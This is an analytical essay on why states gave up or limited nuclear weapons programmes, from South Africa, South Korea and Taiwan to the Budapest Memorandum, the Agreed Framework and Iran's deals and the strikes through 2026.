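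F.W. de Klerk became president of South Africa in September 1989 and at once ordered a study of how to dismantle the country's nuclear bombs. The enrichment plant closed on 1 February 1990, and he issued written orders on 26 February. Technicians began dismantling the bombs in July and had nearly finished by the end of June 1991. South Africa then joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The first inspectors arrived that November. De Klerk kept the bombs secret from the public until 24 March 1993.

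The inspectors therefore had to verify the destruction of weapons they had never seen. De Klerk had appointed a retired physics professor to account for every gram of nuclear material and make sure that workers destroyed the designs. But South African History Online notes that the loss of the records made the programme's history harder to reconstruct. Outsiders were suspicious. Green Left's *ANC demands full truth on nuclear weapons* reported an estimate by Gary Milhollin, a weapons expert in Washington, that six bombs would have needed 150 kg of enriched uranium. That left 250 kg of South Africa's supposed stock unexplained. At NTI's figure of 55 kg per bomb, six bombs would have used 330 kg, leaving 70 kg unexplained.

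Inspectors examined how much uranium the plant could have produced. In September 1993, the IAEA found it reasonable to conclude that the quantity was consistent with what South Africa had declared. In August 1994 it confirmed the dismantlement of the six bombs and the unfinished seventh. It could verify this long afterwards because the uranium produced could be compared with the uranium accounted for, and because the government opened its sites and surviving records.

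The rival explanation is that the outgoing government did not want its successor to inherit the bomb. De Klerk was about to negotiate with the African National Congress (ANC), the main movement against apartheid, which was likely to win any free election. The National Interest's *Why South Africa Built Nuclear Weapons and Gave Up Nuclear Weapons* reports that de Klerk denied this motive, but suggests that his security services probably did not share his view.

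The timing fits both accounts, since the enrichment plant closed about a year after the Angolan settlement and one day before de Klerk lifted the ban on the ANC. Official statements don't help much in deciding between them, because de Klerk and Stumpf both had reason to prefer a story about regional peace to one about keeping the bomb from a black government. *South Africa* (1993), a CIA daily intelligence brief, reported de Klerk's explanation without adding evidence.

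The South African government's motives are clearer from what it did with the remains of the programme. It destroyed the designs, although the NPT did not require this, as one would expect if it wanted to keep them from the ANC. But it kept the enriched uranium, the hardest part of a bomb to obtain, and planned to use it to make medical isotopes. The ANC government inherited that uranium in 1994. By then international inspectors were monitoring it, which may have made the risk acceptable. But a government whose main aim was to deny its successor a bomb would probably have tried to get rid of the uranium.

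South Africa also had something to gain from giving up its bombs. Stumpf writes that officials in the 1980s saw no real benefit in joining the NPT without political reform at home, because the country would remain an outcast. Once reform had begun, membership brought nuclear trade and better relations with the rest of Africa, and the United States lifted its nuclear sanctions. The easing of the threat made the bombs unnecessary, and the end of apartheid made it worthwhile to give them up. De Klerk would probably not have dismantled them if 50,000 Cuban soldiers had been staying in Angola. But a government that expected to remain in power and isolated might well have kept them in storage even after the Cubans left.

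### Argentina and Brazil

Monteiro and Debs find little if any evidence that fear of Brazil drove Argentina's nuclear programme, although many accounts describe the two countries as rivals who learned to trust each other just in time to avoid an arms race. The two had last fought in 1828, and their main quarrel in recent decades was over the use of rivers for hydroelectric power. Monteiro and Debs think both countries wanted technological independence first and a secure energy supply second.

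Argentina came closer to a bomb than this might suggest. In 1968 it began running a small plant that could separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. After American laws of the late 1970s cut off supplies of enriched uranium, it secretly built an enrichment plant, which came to light in 1983. Argentina may not have been seeking a bomb. It hoped to build nuclear-powered submarines, and in 1973 it had turned down a German reactor offer that included the latest enrichment technology, which a government intent on a bomb would probably have wanted. But the enrichment plant was enriching uranium to 20%, and uranium at that level has already been through most of the work needed to reach the 90% or so required for weapons.

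The two governments moved from talking to inspecting over 14 years.

| Year | Step | Who governed |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Joint call for nuclear cooperation | Generals in both countries |
| 1980 | Agreement to cooperate on nuclear fuel | Generals in both countries |
| 1985 | Joint committee on nuclear policy, led by the foreign ministers | Civilians in both countries |
| 1987 | Presidents begin visiting each other's restricted nuclear sites | Civilians in both countries |
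| 1990 | Joint promise to renounce nuclear tests and draft an inspection agreement | Civilians in both countries |
| 1991 | Creation of a joint inspection agency, ABACC | Civilians in both countries |

Cooperation began before civilian rule, but the generals were cooperating against the United States. Both governments had rejected the NPT as discriminatory. They issued their joint call in 1977, after the American vice-president, Walter Mondale, had tried to stop West Germany from supplying Brazil with nuclear technology. They wanted to get round restrictions on nuclear supplies, and neither was offering to give anything up. The visits to restricted sites began only under civilian presidents.

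Civilian rule was not enough by itself either. Raúl Alfonsín, who became president of Argentina in December 1983, still wanted nuclear independence, though he worried about how the programme looked to Brazil and the United States. Argentina and Brazil did not promise to renounce tests until 1990. By then both countries had new presidents, Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor de Mello, who wanted closer relations with the United States. The rival explanation is that Argentina and Brazil gave up their nuclear ambitions to improve their standing with the United States, and that trust between them only made this easier.

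ABACC, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine sites and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. A further agreement in December 1991 brought in the IAEA, so both the neighbouring country and an international body check each country's nuclear material. Such an arrangement is easiest to accept when neither side has much to fear from what the other's inspectors might learn. If Monteiro and Debs are right about the motives, the case is not evidence that reassurance ends a programme driven by fear, but it does show two governments building up mutual inspection step by step before suspicion had turned into an arms race.

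### South Korea

South Korea began a nuclear weapons programme despite strong American protection. In the late 1960s, it had a defence treaty with the United States and hosted more than 50,000 American troops as well as American nuclear weapons.

Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, argues that American plans to withdraw troops led South Korea to start its nuclear programme. North Korea was already a threat. In January 1968 its commandos tried to kill South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, in his residence, and a week later its navy seized an American ship. In 1970 Richard Nixon announced that he would withdraw one of the two American divisions in South Korea, cutting the force from 61,000 to about 40,000. Park had sent troops to fight in Vietnam and believed that this would prevent any such cut. That August the vice-president, Spiro Agnew, declared in Seoul that all the American troops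 would be gone within five years.

In the same month Park's government set up two agencies that went on to study whether South Korea could build nuclear weapons, and a programme began in earnest in 1972. By 1974 South Korea had signed a contract with a French company to design a plant for extracting plutonium, and it was seeking a suitable reactor from Canada. The programme had not got far beyond this, and its design team consisted of some physicists and an explosives technician.

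Lanoszka points out that North Korea had been hostile for years without provoking a nuclear programme in South Korea, and that the number of American soldiers in the South fell while the number of American nuclear weapons there did not. He thinks allies care so much about soldiers because troops can fight off an invasion and their presence makes it hard for the protector to stay out of a war. He has no document that directly ties the withdrawal to the decision to seek a bomb, so the evidence for the link is the timing and Park's repeated protests. The threat from the North also mattered, because without it Park would have had little reason to mind the troops leaving.

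American officials discovered South Korea's nuclear weapons programme at the end of 1974, and Gerald Ford's administration responded with both pressure and reassurance. It threatened to withhold loans for a nuclear power station and pressed other countries to stop supplying sensitive technology. South Korea was vulnerable to this pressure because imports had grown from less than a tenth to more than half of its energy, it was counting on nuclear power, and the United States supplied most of the uranium on the market. To reassure South Korea, Ford told President Park that American troops would stay. His administration also shelved a Pentagon plan to restructure those forces and offered advanced weapons. South Korea joined the NPT in 1975, and France later withdrew its help.

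Ford's successor, Jimmy Carter, nearly undid the settlement. He campaigned on removing American forces from South Korea, and in November 1976, the month he was elected, Park told an adviser to develop the nuclear industry fully "without making much noise". In December South Korea set up an institute to work on nuclear fuel, including the extraction of plutonium. In May 1977 Carter ordered a complete withdrawal by 1982. The CIA reported in 1978 that South Korean nuclear officials wanted to keep the option of a bomb open. Carter eventually dropped his plan, but in the 1980s South Korean scientists carried out experiments with plutonium and enriched uranium that broke the country's agreements with the IAEA.

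Ladha (2017), in *In the Shadow of the Umbrella*, finds that South Korea's President Park first wanted an arsenal but, after the Americans found out, settled for a latent capability, meaning the knowledge, people and equipment that let a state restart a programme it has stopped. Political scientists call this nuclear hedging. Levite, in *Never Say Never Again*, distinguishes it from nuclear reversal and warns that some states that have held back may resume work on weapons. South Korea still doubts American protection. According to Ryu (2025), an American troop withdrawal under Donald Trump could drive Seoul to seek a bomb again.

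The main rival explanation of why Park stopped is economic. The political scientist Etel Solingen argues that Park's survival in office depended on growth through exports, which a nuclear programme put at risk. Lanoszka replies that a leader who put growth first would not have started such a programme, but Park may have expected to keep it secret. Because the strongest American threats were economic, Solingen's explanation is hard to separate from the one based on American pressure.

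### Taiwan

Taiwan's programme lasted longer, and its protector was withdrawing. China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964. Taiwan had a defence treaty with the United States, but its president, Chiang Kai-shek, already expected Washington to seek better relations with Beijing. He began a weapons programme in 1967. By 1973 Taiwan was running a Canadian research reactor that could yield at least 10 kg of weapons-grade plutonium a year, enough for a bomb. It also had a small laboratory for extracting the plutonium and was trying to buy a full-sized plant from West Germany. Late in 1974 the CIA estimated that Taiwan would be able to make a nuclear device in about five years.

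Over the next two decades, Taiwan repeatedly gave assurances that American officials then found it had broken. The United States persuaded West Germany to block the sale of the plant. Ford's administration formally demanded that Taiwan abandon its programme, and Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, warned his ambassador not to sound satisfied with any assurances he received. Under Carter, the United States demanded that Taiwan place its nuclear sites under a bilateral agreement, end its fuel work and hand over its plutonium. Taiwan gave in, but American officials then discovered a secret uranium enrichment programme, which they shut down in the summer of 1978.

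The United States ended its defence treaty with Taiwan after recognising Beijing in 1979. In the 1980s Taiwanese scientists resumed work on plutonium and started building a new laboratory for it. They failed because American intelligence had recruited Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, who defected and revealed the work. The United States and the IAEA had the new laboratory shut. The United States also forced Taiwan to close the reactor by threatening to stop deliveries of the heavy water it needed.

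Taiwan therefore stopped although its security was getting worse. Lanoszka attributes this more to American spying than to sanctions. Some scholars credit an American law that threatened to cut off aid to countries acquiring enrichment technology without adequate safeguards, but he notes that Taiwan's secret enrichment programme came to light within a year of the law taking effect. Other things may also have held Taiwan back. A vice-minister of defence had told Chiang in the 1960s that the bomb was beyond the country's resources. The American guarantee was fading but still gave Washington some influence. Ladha concludes that Chiang and his son, who succeeded him, aimed for a latent capability rather than working weapons to avoid losing American support altogether.

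### Protection and the threat to withdraw it

Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues from West Germany's pursuit of the bomb between 1954 and 1969 that a protector may also need to threaten to abandon its ally, contrary to the usual view that an ally with a security guarantee has no need for a bomb. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, sets out the reasoning, which is that an ally in serious danger can never be sure its protector will still be there in twenty years, so it will want both the guarantee and the bomb. By Gerzhoy's count, 12 of the 27 states under American protection in the Cold War explored or pursued nuclear weapons. To stop such an ally, the protector has to threaten to leave if the ally builds a bomb and promise to stay if it doesn't. The threat works best on an ally that cannot defend itself alone.

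Lanoszka objects that if allies want the bomb because they fear abandonment, threatening to abandon them should make them want it more. The objection is strong when the protector seems likely to leave anyway, but weaker when the threat is truly conditional, because the ally can then keep its protection by complying. The ally has to believe both the threat to leave and the promise to stay. In 1977, while planning to withdraw the troops, Carter wanted to tell Park that any move to produce nuclear weapons would end the security relationship. Lanoszka calls the threat vacuous because Park stood to lose much of his protection whatever he did.

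It is unclear how hard Washington pressed Seoul before that. Some South Korean and American participants said decades later that American officials had threatened to end the alliance, but Lanoszka finds no document in which anyone plainly made that threat. The best evidence from the time is a note by the British ambassador. He wrote that his American colleague said he had been ordered to threaten an end to economic aid and the removal of American nuclear weapons. If the note is accurate, the South Korean case supports a milder version of Gerzhoy's argument, in which the protector threatens to reduce its protection and also applies economic pressure.

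Scholars disagree about West Germany too. Miller finds it convincing that American coercion and assurances together made the Germans back down, while Lanoszka thinks domestic politics and prestige also mattered and that particular American threats achieved less. Miller also asks how much reassurance is enough. West Germany hosted hundreds of thousands of American soldiers and had access to American nuclear weapons, yet it considered building a bomb again when Lyndon Johnson's administration dropped a plan for a shared nuclear force.

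Lanoszka's main conclusion is that alliances are better at preventing nuclear programmes than at stopping them. To prevent one, a protector only has to keep its promises credible, mostly by leaving its troops in place. Stopping one is harder because the protector has to regain the ally's trust, often while the circumstances that damaged it persist. Ford was still trying to reassure Park in the spring of 1975, when communist victories in Cambodia and South Vietnam brought American credibility in the region to its lowest point.

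Part of the difference may come from which allies start programmes. Those that start one despite a guarantee are probably the most frightened or the most determined, and would be harder to restrain at any stage. Some of the 15 protected states that never tried for a bomb might not have wanted one anyway, so we can't conclude that protection held them back. Case histories can't settle this, though cross-national statistics may help. But if Lanoszka is even partly right, promises of protection work best before laboratories, budgets and careers depend on a programme, and large AI developers passed that point some time ago.

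### Where fear eased and where pressure did the work

South Africa is the clearest example of a government that stopped after its main threat had receded. Argentina and Brazil probably had little fear to begin with. South Korea is a mixed case. Ford eased the fear that Nixon's troop withdrawal had caused, but North Korea was as dangerous as before, and the threats to South Korea's nuclear industry may have mattered more than the reassurance. In Taiwan the fear grew, and outsiders forced the government to stop.

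South Africa, Argentina and Brazil have not resumed weapons work, but South Korea and Taiwan both returned to suspect research after promising to stop. They may have relapsed because governments that are coerced into stopping still have their reasons for wanting a bomb and keep seeking one, or because they had much more dangerous enemies nearby than the other three countries did. Ukraine and Libya, which gave up weapons or a programme in return for promises, are a better test of whether a bargain lasts.

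None of these governments was one of two leading powers racing each other. South Korea and Taiwan depended on a much stronger state that could protect them, spy on them and cut off their fuel. No state has comparable power over both the United States and China. Argentina and Brazil were equals, but neither led the world in nuclear technology, and both faced pressure from Washington. South Africa had no rival that might finish a bomb while it dismantled its own. Its government had feared an army in Angola and could watch that army leave, so it did not need to trust anyone's promise about hidden weapons work.

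## Nuclear programmes given up for promises, and how the promises held

South Africa dismantled its nuclear bombs after the army it feared had begun to withdraw. Ukraine, Libya, North Korea and Iran gave up or limited a nuclear capability in return for promises from other governments. Ukraine was later invaded, Libya's government was overthrown, North Korea tested a nuclear weapon, and Iran was hit by air strikes. Whether these cases show that a frightened government should never disarm for a promise, as many conclude, depends on who broke each bargain and when.

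### The commitment problem

In a 1995 article, *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon argued that the commitment problem is especially severe when states bargain over a source of power, because whoever gives it up will be weaker in the next dispute. The Soviet Union invaded Finland in 1939 after Finland refused to hand over the islands and border land Stalin wanted. Finland had refused partly because giving them up would have put the Soviet Union in a better position to demand more.

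Nuclear programmes give states bargaining power in the same way. Suppose an outside government values a stopped programme at 10 a year and pays 6 a year in aid to keep it stopped. If the programme could restart, ending the aid would save 6 but put 10 at risk, so the government keeps paying. If the other state has already shipped its equipment abroad, the government can end the aid, save 6 and lose nothing. The more thoroughly a state disarms, the less reason others have to keep rewarding it. Even when the programme can restart, the aid is secure only while the outside government values the freeze at more than 6, and a new president may value it at 4.

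The disarming state may cheat too. If a hidden programme is worth 3 a year to it and it would lose the 6 in aid if caught, it gains on average by cheating whenever the chance of being caught is below one half. Inspectors can raise that chance, but only for the places and materials they are allowed to see.

Governments can get round the problem by exchanging concessions in small steps, so that neither side ever has much to gain by walking away. They may also keep a promise for the sake of their reputation. The four bargains relied on these methods to very different degrees.

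### Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

The break-up of the Soviet Union in 1991 left Ukraine with the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal, including about 1,900 warheads for long-range missiles and bombers. Ukraine could not fire them because the codes and the command system stayed in Moscow, so Prosser (2017), in *Much Ado about Nothing?*, leaves it off his list of nuclear reversals. Högklint (2025), in *The Four (not so noble) Truths about Nuclear Governance*, thinks that Ukraine could have turned the weapons into its own programme. Ukraine had a large missile factory and plenty of engineers, but no plant for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, so it would probably have needed years and a great deal of money. It therefore gave up the chance of a deterrent, which is worth less than a working one.

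According to Högklint, keeping the warheads would also have made Ukraine an international outcast just as it was seeking recognition as an independent democracy, and it would have had trouble getting help from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Russia would probably have taken action too.

Ukraine, Russia and the United States settled the practical terms in January 1994. Ukraine would send the warheads to Russia for dismantling, Russia would give back the value of their uranium as fuel for Ukrainian power stations, and the United States would provide at least $175 million towards the cost of dismantling. The political promises came on 5 December 1994, when Ukraine joined the NPT and signed the Budapest Memorandum with Russia, Britain and the United States. The three nuclear powers undertook to:

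- respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders;
- refrain from threatening or using force against it, except in self-defence or as the UN Charter allows;
- refrain from economic coercion aimed at its sovereign rights;
- seek immediate action by the UN Security Council if Ukraine suffered aggression, or a threat of aggression, "in which nuclear weapons are used";
- not use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, unless it attacked them in alliance with a nuclear power;
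- consult if a question arose about these commitments.

Only the Security Council clause and the promise to consult call for any action after an attack on Ukraine, and neither obliges anyone to defend it. Russia has a veto in the Security Council.

Kyiv knew the difference and asked Washington for a binding guarantee. Högklint recounts that the American government refused because a guarantee would have required it to intervene if Ukraine were attacked. The most likely attacker was Russia, so the United States would have been promising to fight a nuclear power for a state outside NATO. Such a treaty would also have needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate. American officials therefore insisted on the word "assurances" in the English text. The Ukrainian and Russian texts use a word that also means "guarantees", which may help explain why so many Ukrainians later felt that the United States had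 broken its promise.

Ukraine kept its side in full. The last warheads left by June 1996, and American inspectors could check the destruction of missiles, silos and bombers under START I, a treaty on long-range weapons that Ukraine had joined. The fuel and the money also arrived. Each side could count what the other delivered. The promise about borders was harder to enforce because it had to last indefinitely and involved no deliveries to count or payment to withhold.

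The memorandum's assurances to Ukraine held for a little over 19 years, until Russia seized Crimea in early 2014 and sent forces into the Donbas region in the east. Vladimir Putin suggested that the revolution in Kyiv that February had produced a new state, with which Russia had signed nothing. Britain and the United States called for the consultations that the memorandum provides for, but Russia stayed away. Högklint notes that Russia had described the assurances as non-binding in 2011, and the United States had done the same in 2013. In February 2022 Russia invaded the whole country. Western governments sent weapons and imposed sanctions but did not send troops, and Högklint argues that Russia's nuclear arsenal limited their support.

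Högklint goes further than the evidence in concluding that the case showed nuclear weapons to be the only sure way for a state to stay safe. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania border Russia, have no nuclear weapons and were once part of the Soviet Union, yet Russia has not invaded them since they joined NATO in 2004 and gained its guarantee of defence. Kazakhstan received assurances much like Ukraine's and has kept its borders without such a guarantee, perhaps because Moscow wanted less from it. Russia's leaders may have cared more about Ukraine than about any of these countries, so the comparison can't prove that a guarantee would have deterred them. But it does suggest that Ukraine's problem was the kind of promise it received, and above all that the promise came from the state it feared.

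### Libya

Libya's bargain was the least formal of the four. On 19 December 2003, after about nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States, Muammar Gaddafi's government announced that it would eliminate its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, give up its longer-range missiles and accept wider IAEA inspections. No treaty set out what Libya would get in return. American and British officials held out the prospect of an end to sanctions and a return to normal relations. Gaddafi also hoped for security guarantees that would protect Libya's sovereignty and his own rule, but Högklint reports that these were quickly dropped from the talks.

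The United States had invaded Iraq in March 2003, citing weapons of mass destruction, and American officials liked to credit the invasion for Libya's decision. Högklint considers this unclear, since Gaddafi may have been finishing a process he had begun earlier. Libyan envoys had raised disarmament with American officials in 1999, when sanctions were the main concern. In October 2003, with talks under way, Western governments also intercepted a ship carrying parts for Libya's centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Prosser offers another explanation, placing Libya among the states that gave up nuclear ambitions as they came out of diplomatic isolation and got into fewer disputes with other countries.

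Libya's programme was far from producing a bomb. Libya had ordered 10,000 centrifuges from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan, but most of what arrived was parts, without the spinning rotors. It had tested only a handful of centrifuges. It also had drawings of a warhead that its own engineers could not build.

Libya's disarmament was fast and easy to check because the equipment left the country. In January 2004 the United States flew out about 25 tonnes of documents and components, and a ship took much more in March. IAEA inspectors examined the sites and interviewed the staff. The United States lifted most of its trade sanctions during 2004, and in 2006 it restored full diplomatic relations and took Libya off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. According to Högklint, Libyan officials were complaining by 2005 that they had been humiliated and cheated, especially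 by claims that the Iraq war had caused their decision to disarm. The dates suggest that sanctions relief was slow but eventually came, although Högklint says it stalled.

In February 2011 Libyans rose against Gaddafi, and his forces moved to crush them. The UN Security Council authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, NATO aircraft bombed his army, and rebels killed him that October. One of his sons concluded that "you have to be strong" and can never trust NATO. North Korean officials said Libya had been wrong to trust the West and give up its weapons. Iran's leaders criticised Gaddafi for the same decision and said they had been right to carry on.

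These statements are weaker evidence than they look. North Korea had already tested two bombs by 2011, and Iran had been enriching uranium for five years, so Libya's fate cannot have caused either policy. Both governments also had reason to present their programmes as prudent. Libya's programme was largely unassembled parts in 2003, so it probably would not have given Gaddafi a usable weapon by 2011. Even with one, he probably could not have used it against rebels in his own cities.

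No government had promised in 2003 to keep Gaddafi in power, so NATO broke no written commitment. But this is little comfort to a ruler considering a similar offer. Such a ruler most fears being overthrown, and Libya showed that governments which welcome a state's disarmament may still help to remove its leader when the chance comes. Högklint argues more mildly that support for a popular revolt would have set no bad precedent by itself, but that after eight years in which Libya was poorly rewarded for disarming, it made disarmament look like a step towards regime change.

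### North Korea and the Agreed Framework

The Agreed Framework, which North Korea and the United States signed on 21 October 1994, was much more carefully designed. In 1992 IAEA inspectors had found signs that North Korea had extracted more plutonium than it admitted. In March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, and in the spring of 1994 it unloaded some 8,000 used fuel rods, containing enough plutonium for about five bombs, from its small reactor at Yongbyon. The American government considered bombing the site, but former president Jimmy Carter visited Pyongyang and opened the way to talks.

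The two governments agreed to exchange concessions in stages.

| Stage | North Korea | The United States and its partners |
|---|---|---|
| First three months | Freezes the small reactor, two larger ones under construction and the plutonium plant | Begin oil deliveries and start to ease trade restrictions |
| While building goes on | Keeps the sites frozen under IAEA monitoring and stores the fuel rods safely | Supply 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year |
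| Before key nuclear parts arrive | Lets the IAEA establish how much plutonium it made in the past | Have completed a significant part of the new reactors |
| By the end of the project | Finishes dismantling the frozen sites | Complete two light-water reactors, with 2003 as the target date |

Light-water reactors are the most common kind of nuclear power plant, and it is harder to divert plutonium from them unnoticed. The two reactors in the deal would together have produced about 2,000 megawatts. The United States also agreed to formally assure North Korea that it would not threaten or attack it with nuclear weapons, and both countries agreed to move towards full diplomatic relations.

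North Korea kept the freeze on plutonium. IAEA inspectors lived near the site, and American technicians sealed the fuel rods in canisters. The United States and its partners were late in delivering what they had promised. The Republican Party won control of Congress less than three weeks after the signing, and many of its members disliked paying for the oil, which often arrived behind schedule. Workers first poured concrete for one of the two promised reactors in August 2002, a few months before the target date for finishing both. The United States did not ease most of its trade restrictions until 2000, and it never opened an embassy.

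Meanwhile North Korea was cheating out of the inspectors' sight. In the late 1990s it began to obtain centrifuge technology from Khan's network, which offered a second route to a bomb through enriched uranium. In October 2002 an American envoy confronted North Korean officials about this in Pyongyang. The Americans said afterwards that the North Koreans had admitted it, which the North Koreans denied. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments in November. In December North Korea broke the seals at Yongbyon and expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it withdrew from the NPT. It tested its first bomb in October 2006. The statement announcing the test, which Prosser quotes, complained of American moves to "isolate and stifle" the country.

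Supporters of the agreement can point to the bombs that North Korea did not build. The small reactor could make about 6 kg of plutonium a year, roughly enough for one bomb, so the eight-year freeze prevented about eight bombs. It also kept the plutonium in the fuel rods, enough for about five more, out of reach. The two larger reactors mattered far more. By common American estimates, they could together have made about 275 kg a year, enough for more than 40 bombs at 6 kg each. They decayed during the freeze, and North Korea never finished them. The United States spent roughly $400 million on the agreement, most of it on oil.

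Critics reply that North Korea took the oil while it prepared another route to the bomb, and that the agreement left the question of its past plutonium until the end, when it would have been most awkward to answer. Both criticisms are fair. The freeze did not change what North Korea wanted, and twelve years after signing the deal it had a bomb. The Agreed Framework failed to halt the programme, but it did well at slowing it for eight years. The governments that gained this time did not use it to finish the reactors, establish relations or settle the conflict that had made North Korea want a bomb.

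In a later and shorter-lived deal, North Korea agreed to declare and disable its nuclear programmes. In return, it got back $25 million in frozen funds, received thousands of tonnes of oil and was taken off the American terrorism list. Högklint writes that North Korea had abandoned its commitments by 2009 and revealed new uranium plants in late 2010. He blames the failure partly on American policy, which has shifted between threats, patience and summit meetings, sometimes under the same president.

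### Iran: the limits of 2015

In July 2015, Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. Sanctions had caused high inflation and a fall in its currency. Unlike Libya, Iran kept its nuclear industry and accepted restrictions on it.

| | Before | Limit | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed centrifuges | About 19,000 | 6,104, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium | 10 years |
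| Level of enrichment | Up to 20%, until early 2014 | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Stock of low-enriched uranium | About 10,000 kg | 300 kg | 15 years |
| Underground plant at Fordow | Enriching uranium | No enrichment | 15 years |

Iran also removed the core of an unfinished reactor that could have made plutonium and filled it with concrete. IAEA inspectors gained access to the whole supply chain, from uranium mines to the workshops that made centrifuge parts. If Iran refused them entry to a suspicious site, the other parties could require it to open the site within 24 days. The American government estimated that the limits lengthened the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. That year was the response window, the time the other parties would have to act between detecting a breakout and losing their position.

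In return, the UN, the European Union and the United States lifted their nuclear sanctions in January 2016, once the IAEA had confirmed that Iran had taken the first steps. If Iran cheated, any of the parties could bring back the UN sanctions, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto their return. Iran had no equivalent remedy if the United States cheated, and could only restart its centrifuges.

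Over the next two years the IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, apart from small excesses of heavy water. Donald Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. He objected that the limits would expire and that the deal did nothing about Iran's missiles or its allies in the region. His critics answered that he was giving up working limits for others he had not secured. The European governments stayed in the deal but could not persuade their companies to risk American penalties by trading with Iran.

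Iran waited about a year after the American withdrawal, then in July 2019 exceeded first the limit on its uranium stock and then the 3.67% enrichment cap. It dropped the remaining limits in steps that it said it would reverse if sanctions relief returned, and started enriching to 60% in 2021. Högklint says that Iran resumed work on its nuclear weapons programme after the withdrawal, but the public evidence does not establish this. Enriching to 60% brings a state close to a bomb but does not show that it has decided to build one. According to Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), the IAEA and Western governments believe Iran had an organised weapons programme up to 2003.

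### Iran: the strikes and the position at the end of 2026

American and Iranian negotiators tried again in 2025. Iran turned down an American offer on 9 June, reportedly because it would have banned all enrichment on Iranian soil, which the JCPOA had allowed. An IAEA report, printed by the Iranian news site Tabnak in *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), describes what followed. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement for failing since 2019 to explain nuclear material at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran from 13 to 24 June, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. A new inspection arrangement, signed in Cairo in September, lasted until 20 November, when Iran declared it void.

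By then Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for as many as ten bombs if it enriched the material further. Since the strikes, nobody outside Iran has been able to confirm where that uranium is. IAEA inspectors had been visiting Iranian sites almost daily before the strikes, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

Talks resumed in February 2026. A third round ended in Geneva on 26 February without a deal, and The Japan News' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Says It’s Unable to Verify Whether Iran Has Suspended* (2026) reported that technical talks would follow in Vienna the next week. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

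After a ceasefire in April, the two governments agreed in June on a 14-point memorandum that combined security assurances with inducements. *US releases official agreement with Iran*, by Treene, Liptak and Salem, prints the full text. Both sides promised not to start a war or threaten force against each other. The United States promised to end its naval blockade, to lift all sanctions on a schedule still to be agreed, and to work with partners on a plan worth at least $300 billion to rebuild Iran. Iran repeated that it would not develop nuclear weapons and agreed to leave its programme as it stood. It also agreed, at a minimum, to dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision. The two sides left the details to a final deal, due within 60 days, and the published text did not require Iran to readmit inspectors before then.

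The memorandum lasted about three weeks. Its wording was vague, as The Irish Times' *Why has the Iran-US ceasefire memorandum frayed?* (2026) pointed out, and the two sides disagreed over who controlled shipping in the Strait of Hormuz before they reached the nuclear questions. Iranian officials quoted in Daily Pakistan's *Iran officially suspends Islamabad MoU, escalating attacks in Gulf* counted casualties from American strikes beginning on 6 July. Each government said the other had broken the agreement first. Iran's spokesman, quoted in Gulf News' *Tehran declares it will halt obligations under MoU*, called the principle "commitment for commitment", meaning that Iran would keep its promises only while the United States kept its own.

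At the beginning of December 2026, neither Iran nor the United States was offering to make the first concession. Iran wanted the United States to meet seven conditions before Iran would reopen the Strait of Hormuz or negotiate further. These included an end to the blockade, the release of frozen funds and, according to Wattan News Agency's *مضيق هرمز في قلب المواجهة*, guarantees that the United States would not interfere in Iran's internal affairs. Trump regarded the blockade as enough and said, "We don't think we need an agreement any longer," according to IBTimes UK's *'Nobody Else Can Export Oil Either'*. On 4 December, CBS News' *Live Updates* reported that he had said new Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel had a new government. Qatar was still passing messages between the two sides, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long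 deadlock* (2026).

Iran still bars inspectors from the bombed sites. In November it told the IAEA that it would not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Iran has some grounds for suspicion, since both attacks followed critical IAEA findings and Washington has offered up to $20 million for information about the programme, but a government hiding uranium for a bomb would give the same reasons for refusing inspections.

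The strikes may have slowed the programme too. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in the autumn that he saw no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding the damaged plants, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). But the strikes also left other governments knowing less about Iran's enriched uranium. In 2017 they knew how much Iran had and where it was, and at the end of 2026 they know neither.

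### The case that promises are worthless

Russia attacked Ukraine, whose borders it had promised to respect. The United States left a deal that Iran was keeping, and in 2026 its promise not to use force lasted only weeks. Twice, the United States or Israel attacked Iran while negotiations were still open, so negotiating did not protect Iran either. North Korea cheated, broke two agreements and kept its bombs, and nobody has invaded it. Högklint argues that, on this record, states benefit from building nuclear weapons and endanger themselves by giving them up.

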